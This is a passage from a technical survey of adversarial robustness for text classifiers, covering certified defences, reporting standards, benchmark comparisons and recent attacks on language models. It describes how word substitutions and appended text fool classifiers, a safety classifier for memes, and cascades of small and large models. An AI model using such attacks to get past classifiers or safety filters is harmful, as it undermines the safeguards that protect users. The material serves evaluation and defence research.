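| AG News | 80% | 93.9% | 93.3% | 2 | 2 |
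| IMDB | 90% | 86.9% | 88.3% | 2 | 2 |
| SpamAssassin (emails) | 90% | 97.7% | 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN | 90% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews | 95% | 90.1% | 92.1% | 7 | 8 |

Where the medians are equal, deletion gives the stronger guarantee, because its radius covers edits of any kind. On the emails and LUN, the median is the highest that a 90% rate allows. On IMDB it is only two, probably because a few words often determine whether a review is favourable.

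The attack results in *CERT-ED* can mislead because each attack had only ten minutes per text, and running out of time counted as a failed attack. Under TextFooler, which only substitutes words, deletion kept more accuracy than masking (RanMASK) on AG News (56.1% against 48.5%). Under CLARE, which can also insert words, deletion kept less (67.9% against 77.3%), although its certificate covers insertions and RanMASK's does not. Classifying with deletion is about three times as fast as with masking because the copies are shorter, so CLARE averaged 8,891 queries against deletion and only 4,253 against masking. A slower classifier can therefore look more robust because the attacker has time for fewer queries. It would have been fairer to limit the number of queries instead of the time.

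### Deletion rates that depend on length

A single deletion rate suits some texts better than others. At 90%, a 20-word message keeps two words on average, and a 1,000-word article keeps 100, far more than the classifier may need. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore raise the rate with the length $n$ of the text:

$$p(n) = \max\left(p_{\min},\; 1 - \frac{k}{n}\right).$$

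Above the minimum rate, every copy keeps about $k$ words. With $k = 25$, the rate is 0.9 for a 250-word text and 0.975 for a 1,000-word text, and the limit for substitutions rises from six to 27.

The rate depends on the input, so this method needs the third check in the list above. Inserting one word into a 250-word text raises the rate from 0.9 to about 0.9004 for *every* word, and the simple formulas no longer apply. Huang and colleagues account for this change in their proof. For each number of edits, they go through all combinations of insertions, deletions and substitutions, calculate the edited text's length and rate, and find the lowest vote share that any base classifier could produce on it. A step that depends on the input is therefore acceptable if the bound accounts for that dependence, which CluCERT's proof does not do. The printed algorithm returns the first radius that fails,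 but the explanation beside it describes the last one that passes.

Adapting the rate increased the average certified radius by more than 50% on average across four datasets and lowered ordinary accuracy by at most two percentage points. The gains were largest for long texts. For the shorter half of the Yelp reviews, the results were mixed.

Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of texts in the certified set grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a text of a few hundred words, each further edit multiplies the number of texts by a few million, so 30 orders of magnitude correspond to only four or five more edits. The radius is easier to interpret than the number of texts, nearly all of which are nonsense.

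### Words and subword tokens

Language models read subword tokens, but CERT-ED randomly deletes whole words, separated by spaces, before the model's own tokeniser splits the remaining text. The tokeniser is therefore part of the base classifier, and the radius counts words, regardless of how many tokens each one becomes.

If the random step removed subword tokens instead, the radius would count tokens. Replacing a one-token word with a three-token synonym takes three edits: one substitution and two insertions. A radius of six token edits then guarantees robustness to only two such replacements, and a Hamming certificate over tokens covers none because it allows only substitutions.

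An unfamiliar split can also hurt accuracy when the text stays the same, as Steger and colleagues found with Llama. When they fine-tuned the model on texts split with enough randomness, its accuracy stayed almost constant at every level of splitting they tested and did not suffer on the usual splits. Including randomly split examples in the prompt helped less. On a task about the letters inside words, random splits lowered the accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model from 83.8% to 72.3% without those examples and from 86.4% to 80.7% with them.

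These results measure accuracy on altered splits and don't certify robustness to word substitution. Voting over random splits wouldn't certify it either, because every split of the altered text still spells out the attacker's word, so the original and altered texts would never produce the same copy. The training might still help with misspelt or rare words, which often break into unfamiliar pieces, but that needs a separate test.

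### Cheaper certificates that hold on average

A certificate by voting usually takes thousands of model runs per text. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces most of these runs with a quick test called the proxy. The proxy makes one random copy of the input and approves the prediction if the model's score for the predicted class exceeds a threshold.

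To set the threshold, they run the full certificate on a sample of unlabelled inputs, a few hundred in their image experiments. The proxy can be wrong only about inputs that fail the full certificate, so they choose a threshold at which those inputs rarely pass it, with a margin for what an attacker could change. In the image experiments, each new input then takes 51 runs instead of 2,000, with 50 to determine the label and one to test its robustness.

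The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over future inputs. For any attack within the budget,

$$\Pr\,[\text{the attack changed the prediction and the proxy approved it}] \le \alpha.$$

An ordinary voting certificate also has an error probability, but it comes from the random copies of one text. Here the probability includes the choice of text, so the proxy can be wrong every time about certain texts, as long as they are rare. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that the error rate can exceed $\alpha$ within a single class. The guarantee also requires the unaltered inputs to resemble those in the sample.

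They tested the proxy on AG News with CERT-ED as the full certificate. The full certificate covers any $r$ edits, and the proxy covers $r$ insertions.

| Edits or insertions $r$ | Full certificate, correct and certified | Proxy, correct and approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.7% | 66.3% |
| 2 | 75.2% | 43.6% |
| 3 | 60.3% | 23.5% |
| 4 | 38.2% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 14.5% | 4.5% |

Their default $\alpha$ is 5% of *all* inputs, which can be a large share of the approved ones. At $r = 4$, the guarantee allows almost half of the approvals to be wrong. At $r = 5$, the proxy approves fewer than 5% of the texts, so the guarantee would hold even if every approval were wrong.

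The last column is therefore not certified accuracy. Subtracting $\alpha$ from it gives a lower bound on robust accuracy that holds on average, because at most a share $\alpha$ of the inputs can be approved without passing the full certificate. This bound is 61.3% for one insertion and uninformative for five. Running the full certificate only on inputs that the proxy rejects recovers most of the lost coverage but saves much less time, and the guarantee still holds only on average.

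### Certifying text and images together

Some classifiers classify a text together with an image. In a hateful meme, for example, the caption and the picture can each be harmless alone. Separate certificates for the text and the image don't certify the pair, because each holds only if the other part stays unchanged. If the winning vote share can fall by 0.3 before the label changes, and the worst changes to the text and to the image each lower it by 0.2, then either change alone is safe, but making both may change the label.

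Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, give the attacker a joint budget of $d$ changed or added text tokens and an image change of length at most $\epsilon$. They replace tokens at random and add Gaussian noise to the pixels. They sort the possible noisy copies by the same ratio of probabilities as Lee and colleagues. Because the two kinds of noise are independent, the ratio for a text-image pair is the product of the ratios for its text and its image. One threshold on this product determines the worst classifier, which separate thresholds for text and image generally can't do.

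This guarantee holds for each input, with a stated probability of error, but it covers only the verdict "unsafe". The system flags a pair as unsafe when the share of unsafe votes exceeds 0.0046%, or about one in 22,000, instead of one half. With 10,000 copies and a 1% chance of error, four unsafe votes are enough to confirm the verdict on an unaltered pair. This low threshold makes it hard for an attacker to hide unsafe content, but it could also flag many harmless pairs, and the certificate doesn't limit these false alarms. Its radii therefore can't be compared with those for majority votes.

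Delattre and colleagues tested LLaVA-Guard, a safety classifier for text and images, on 400 memes that it considered unsafe only when text and image were combined. They report averages for the 100 memes that at least one method could certify, so the averages are higher than they would be for all 400. When the attacker could only append tokens to the text, the joint certificate covered 3.07 tokens on average, compared with 3.26 for a text-only certificate. When the attacker could replace tokens anywhere, the average fell to 0.33 for the joint certificate and 1.02 for the text-only one, so the joint certificate often couldn't cover even one substitution. Computing the joint certificate took about 500 seconds per meme on a data-centre GPU.

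## Comparing models and reporting the result

The same attack can produce very different results against the same kind of classifier. When Yang and colleagues ran TextFooler against ordinary BERT on IMDB reviews, it succeeded on 71% of them, while Morris and colleagues measured 85%. Huang, Yang and colleagues measured 83% in *Word Level Robustness Enhancement* (2022), and Li, Xu and colleagues measured 89% in *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021). The trained networks differed, and so did the permitted replacements, budgets and query limits. Readers can compare such figures only if every report states its rules in full.

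### What a report has to state

The right-hand column of this table fills in a report on an invented classifier that sorts customer complaints by department.

| Item | What to state | Specimen (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | What counts as one change | Whole words, before the tokeniser runs |
| Test sample | Number of texts, how one chose them, any shortening | 500 complaints, chosen at random; first 100 words of each |
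| Clean accuracy | Accuracy on the same unaltered texts, with counts | 460 of 500 (92.0%) |
| Budget | A count, or a share of a stated length | $r$ = 1, 2 and 3 |
| Index set | The rule for open positions | All words except names, numbers and words without alternatives; typically 40 per text |
| Candidate sets | Source, thresholds, size, result of the human check | Eight counter-fitted neighbours per word, in a published file; readers kept the original label for 97% of sampled replacements |
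| Attack | Search methods, access to the network, query limit | Gradient-guided beam search and a genetic search, 5,000 queries each; a text survives only if both fail |
| Certificate | Method, the set it covers, probability of error | Linear bounds for the same network and sets; no sampling, so no probability of error |

The results, also invented, would then look like this.

| Budget $r$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Unresolved texts |
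|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0% | 85.0% | 78.0% | 35 |
| 2 | 92.0% | 80.0% | 63.0% | 85 |
| 3 | 92.0% | 76.0% | 42.0% | 170 |

With up to three word changes, robust accuracy on this sample is between 42% and 76%. Of the 500 texts, 210 are proven robust. The classifier got 40 wrong before any changes, and the attacks succeeded on another 80. The remaining 170 are unresolved, with neither a proof of robustness nor a successful attack. The midpoint of 59% is not a best estimate, because the width of the range depends on how good the attacks and the bounds are.

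Enumerating the perturbation set can remove some of this uncertainty with little computation. With 40 open positions and eight alternatives at each, the set has 321 texts at $r = 1$, 50,241 at $r = 2$ and 5.1 million at $r = 3$. At 1,000 texts per second, enumeration resolves the 35 unresolved texts at $r = 1$ in eleven seconds and the 85 at $r = 2$ in 71 minutes. The 170 at $r = 3$ would take ten days. A good report therefore gives the exact robust accuracy at small budgets and leaves a gap only where enumeration would take too long.

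The gap applies only to these 500 complaints. An estimate for complaints in general also has sampling error, which is about 3.5 percentage points either way at 95% confidence when accuracy is 80%.

If the certificate came from voting, with a 0.1% chance of error per text, the chance of at least one false bound among the 500 texts could reach 39%. Limiting the chance of error to 0.01% per text keeps it below 5% overall and barely weakens the bounds. With 1,000 unanimous votes, the lower bound on the vote share falls only from 0.993 to 0.991.

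One classifier is more robust than another if its certified accuracy is higher than the other's accuracy under attack on the same texts. At $r = 2$, the invented classifier has a robust accuracy of at least 63%, so a rival that falls to 58% under attack is less robust at that radius. A rival with 66% certified accuracy and 74% accuracy under attack could be better or worse, and it would take more attacks or tighter bounds to find out.

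### Defences trained without a certificate

Many defences make attacks fail more often but come with no proof of robustness. At small budgets, enumeration can still measure their robustness exactly, as it can for any classifier. At larger budgets, the only available measure is accuracy under attack, so a fair comparison depends entirely on the attack used.

The simplest of these defences is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training texts with their original labels. For example, one can translate a text into German and back, or attack the trained network and add the resulting adversarial examples.

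Adversarial training repeats the attack as the network changes. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) proposes a version called A2T ("Attacking to Training").

1. Train the network once through the ordinary texts.
2. Shuffle the texts and attack the current network until the number of adversarial examples reaches 20% of the training set. The attack ranks words by gradient and replaces them with counter-fitted neighbours. It rejects a text if a small language model rates its meaning as too different.
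3. Train on the original and adversarial texts together, minimising $L(x, y) + \alpha L(x_{\text{adv}}, y)$, where $L$ is the loss and $\alpha = 1$ gives both parts equal weight.
4. Repeat the second and third steps twice, with new examples each time.

Speed is the main attraction. On 1,000 IMDB reviews the attack took about 6,000 seconds, roughly a third of TextFooler's time.

Yoo and Qi observe that most earlier studies tested adversarial training only against the attack that supplied the training examples, where improvement is expected. They therefore also ran TextFooler, PWWS, particle swarm search and BAE, which takes its candidates from a masked language model. Across four datasets and two networks, training on their own attacks lowered attack success rates in all but five cases. Back-translation also helped on some datasets but could hurt robustness on the small Movie Review set.

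A third group of defences trains over the region that a word and its synonyms span. If the synonyms have the vectors $v_1, \dots, v_k$, the region contains every mixture

$$v = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_j v_j, \qquad \lambda_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_j = 1.$$

For "superb" at $(2, 1)$ and "fine" at $(1, 0)$, the convex hull is the line segment between the two points, which is much smaller than the box that interval bounds use. Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE) draws the weights $\lambda_j$ from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and combines several predictions at test time. Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC) searches for the weights that raise the loss most. With either method, the network trains only on the mixtures the method generates, so good performance on them does not prove that the network performs well in the rest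 of the region.

### The benchmark of 2021

Li and colleagues compared eleven defences for BERT under the same rules. An attack could use at most 50 synonyms per word and had to keep an automatic similarity score of at least 0.84. It could change up to 30% of the words in AG News items (about 13 words in an item of average length) and 10% in IMDB reviews (about 20 words). The query limit was 50 times the number of words in the text. Defences that rely on synonyms had to build their lists from embeddings other than the attacker's. Defences that combine predictions on several altered copies of a text had to average the scores instead of counting votes.

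The table gives clean accuracy, and accuracy under attack on 1,000 random test texts, for seven of the twelve classifiers. RanMASK is the voting method of Zeng and colleagues, and SAFER is that of Ye and colleagues. FreeLB++, a variant that Li and colleagues developed themselves, ignores synonyms and trains on word vectors shifted by gradient steps to increase the loss, without the usual limit on the size of the shift.

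| Defence | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-ATTACK | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% |
| Adversarial examples added | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% |
| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 42.4% | 90.4% | 28.0% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 32.7% | 87.8% | 19.4% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 91.5% | 39.5% |
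| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% | 92.3% | 22.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% |

The ranking depends on the attack and the dataset. On AG News, FreeLB++ leads by a wide margin under TextFooler but comes seventh of the eleven defences under BERT-ATTACK. Adding adversarial examples ranks second under TextFooler on AG News but joint last on IMDB. As Li and colleagues point out, this defence requires knowing which attack to expect, an advantage most of the others did not have.

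These are historical results for one network, obtained under rules that favour greedy search. Li and colleagues left out genetic and particle swarm search because both were slow and did poorly within the query limit. The figures therefore show resistance to greedy search. A longer or better search could lower all of them, possibly by different amounts.

### When the defender knows the attacker's words

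Three of the defences need a synonym list. In a separate test on AG News, Li and colleagues gave them the attacker's own list, which raised their accuracy under TextFooler considerably.

| Defence | With the attacker's list | With a different list |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6% | 31.8% |
| DNE | 44.9% | 28.7% |
| ASCC | 39.0% | 28.2% |

All three defences do better than RanMASK and added adversarial examples when they have the attacker's list, but worse than both when they don't. A paper could therefore reverse the order by giving the list only to its own method. About 70% of the words in the "different" lists also occurred in the attacker's vocabulary, and for those words the attacker's list covered 73% of the defender's synonyms, so the defences might do even worse against wholly unfamiliar replacements.

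Counting votes instead of averaging scores makes an even larger difference, raising the figure for SAFER with a different list from 31.8% to 78.6%. As described earlier, counting votes misleads TextFooler.

Li and colleagues recommend assuming that the defender can't see the attacker's list. This advice, like the objection to synonym certificates, matters more for a spam filter than for a measurement on published candidate sets. It is best to report both figures and label them.

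### When the attack does not fit the defence

A defence can also look strong because the attack was built for a different network. Yoo and Qi collected 1,000 texts that had fooled ordinary BERT and tested them on BERT after A2T training. Accuracy on the IMDB and Yelp texts rose from 0% to over 70%. But the attack had chosen its word replacements to fool ordinary BERT, and an attacker targeting the A2T-trained model would search for new ones. The success rates of fresh attacks are therefore much better evidence than this transfer test.

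Randomised defences are especially hard to test with a standard attack. Huang and colleagues (2022) first replace some of the submitted words with more common candidates, partly at random, and then take a vote over random substitutions. They say the randomness hinders attackers, because attackers who search by changing one word at a time can no longer tell whether a change helped.

For BERT on IMDB, this defence cut TextFooler's success rate from 82.6% to 3.1%. The reported robust accuracy, 93.5%, is higher than the reported clean accuracy, 93.4%. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy on the same texts, so the two figures must come from different samples.

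Other results in the same experiment suggest that the attack was the weak point. Against an LSTM with this defence, particle swarm search succeeded on 9.9% of IMDB reviews and TextFooler on 3.7%. On single sentences, the rates were 25.8% and 14.7%. There is no particle swarm result for the defended BERT classifier on IMDB, so the most impressive figure comes only from a greedy attack. An adapted attack would average the network's scores over many random copies, use that average to choose replacements, and count votes only to check the final text.

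Their experiments also include SAFER, which kept 85.5% accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler, compared with 39.5% in the benchmark of Li and colleagues. Both tests used BERT, but the first allowed five candidates per word and the benchmark allowed 50. The benchmark also hid the attacker's substitution list from the defender and averaged the scores. Nobody can tell from the two accuracy figures how much each difference contributed to the gap.

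Copying figures from one paper into another's table hides such differences. Bouri and Saoud report that BERT trained with their growth bound matrix keeps 90.6% accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler, 6.2 points more than the best of eleven other defences. They ran TextFooler with its default settings on 500 reviews. Most of the other rows in their table, including the 10.3% for ordinary BERT, match the results of Li and colleagues, who limited the attack to 10% of the words and tested on 1,000 reviews. The table lists SAFER at 9.5% instead of 39.5%, perhaps because of a copying error.

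The comparison therefore has no control. Running the same attack with the same settings on ordinary BERT would show how strong the attack was. In another experiment in the paper, the same training gave the S4 network only 52.6% under TextFooler, so BERT's loss of 1.5 points is surprising enough to call for testing with a second attack.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent evaluations still find large drops in accuracy. Tonni and colleagues trained BERT to predict a reviewer's gender from a Trustpilot review, and TextFooler lowered its accuracy from 81.9% to 8.8%. They also report that BERT classified 4,095 of 5,000 reviews correctly and that the attack produced 3,426 successful examples. Those counts leave 669 correct answers, or 13.4%, which is about 230 more than the reported 8.8% implies. Both figures support the conclusion that BERT is easy to fool.

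*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) tested BERT (110 million parameters), RoBERTa (125 million) and Flan-T5 (250 million). TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on 100 short film-review texts from 48% to 3%, changing about two of nine words on average. The paper reports that no attack succeeded against RoBERTa or Flan-T5, and it calls RoBERTa's result complete resilience.

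There is very little evidence for RoBERTa's robustness. It got 13 of its 20 test texts wrong before any attack, which left seven attempts. An attack that succeeds a third of the time would still fail all seven attempts in about 6% of such tests. The models also faced different attacks. BERT faced both TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK, RoBERTa faced only BERT-ATTACK, and Flan-T5 faced only TextFooler. Gidatkar and colleagues count the 240 queries per attempt as a drawback of RoBERTa's robustness, but those queries are a burden on the attacker, not the defender.

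Low clean accuracy makes the result even harder to interpret. With two classes, an accuracy of 48% is no better than guessing. A program that labels every text "positive" has an attack success rate of 0%, because no substitution can change its output. A low success rate is therefore meaningful only if the classifier is accurate on unaltered texts.

The choice of budget can also make a comparison between models misleading. When Fazla and colleagues attacked misinformation classifiers, most successful attacks changed only one word. Among successes with one to three changed words, an LSTM accounted for the most, followed by BERT and then RoBERTa. Among those with four or more, the order was reversed.

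This does not mean that RoBERTa is the least robust at larger budgets. Suppose an attack fools classifier A on 80 of 100 texts with one change and on 15 more with four, and fools classifier B on 60 with one change and on 35 more with four. B has more successes at exactly four changes because more of its texts were left to fool. But A is less robust at budgets of one to three, and the two are equally robust at four. A report should therefore give the share of texts fooled with *at most* $r$ changes.

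None of these studies isolates the effect of model size. RoBERTa and BERT have nearly the same number of parameters but differ in their training, and which one is more robust depends on the attack. Yoo and Qi found that BERT was more vulnerable to replacements from counter-fitted embeddings and RoBERTa to replacements from a masked language model. Measuring the effect of size would require attacking several sizes of the same model separately, with the same training or prompt and the same perturbation sets. Results from these small networks are a poor guide to the much larger models that organisations now prompt as classifiers.

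### Cascades of small and large models

In a cascade, a small language model answers first, and a decision module, usually another small model, either accepts the answer or passes the text to a large model. This saves money when most texts are easy. Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, attack such systems by appending text that misleads both the small model and the decision module.

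An attack on a cascade whose components the attacker could inspect lowered its accuracy on AG News from 78.0% to 19.5%. An attack aimed at raising cost instead increased the average token cost by 39% and left accuracy at 70.5%. The headline reduction in accuracy of up to 84.6% is relative to the original accuracy, not in percentage points.

Appended texts made for one cascade were then tested, unchanged, on cascades of commercial models. The table shows the accuracy of three of these cascades before and after the attack.

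| Cascade | Whole system | Small model alone | Large model alone | Decision module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 93.5% → 76.0% | 82.5% → 75.0% | 94.5% → 87.0% | 98.5% → 73.0% |
| Second | 94.0% → 74.5% | 81.5% → 71.0% | 94.0% → 88.0% | 96.0% → 74.0% |
| Third | 91.0% → 75.5% | 80.0% → 72.0% | 92.0% → 89.0% | 91.0% → 71.5% |

Without an attack, each cascade is about as accurate as its large model. Under attack, its accuracy is within four points of its small model's, and it loses more accuracy than either model does alone. The decision module accepts wrong answers from the small model, so the large model never receives texts that it would have classified correctly. Testing only the large model would therefore greatly overstate the cascade's robustness.

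The large models lost 3 to 7.5 points and the small ones 7.5 to 10.5. The difference is consistent with larger models being more robust, but the attack was an easier test for them because Sun and colleagues had aimed it at small models and decision modules.

The figures also can't be compared with those for word substitution, because a test with a budget of three substitutions doesn't measure robustness to an attacker who may add a string of new tokens. The same structural weakness could exist for substitutions, but someone would have to measure it with the whole cascade as the classifier.

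If both models are robust on a text's perturbation set, the cascade classifies the text correctly whichever model the decision module chooses. The share of texts with certificates for both models is therefore a lower bound on the cascade's robust accuracy. A certificate for the large model alone is not enough, because a substitution may stop the text from reaching that model. If the small model has certificates for 60% of the texts and the large one for 85%, at least 45% of the texts have both.
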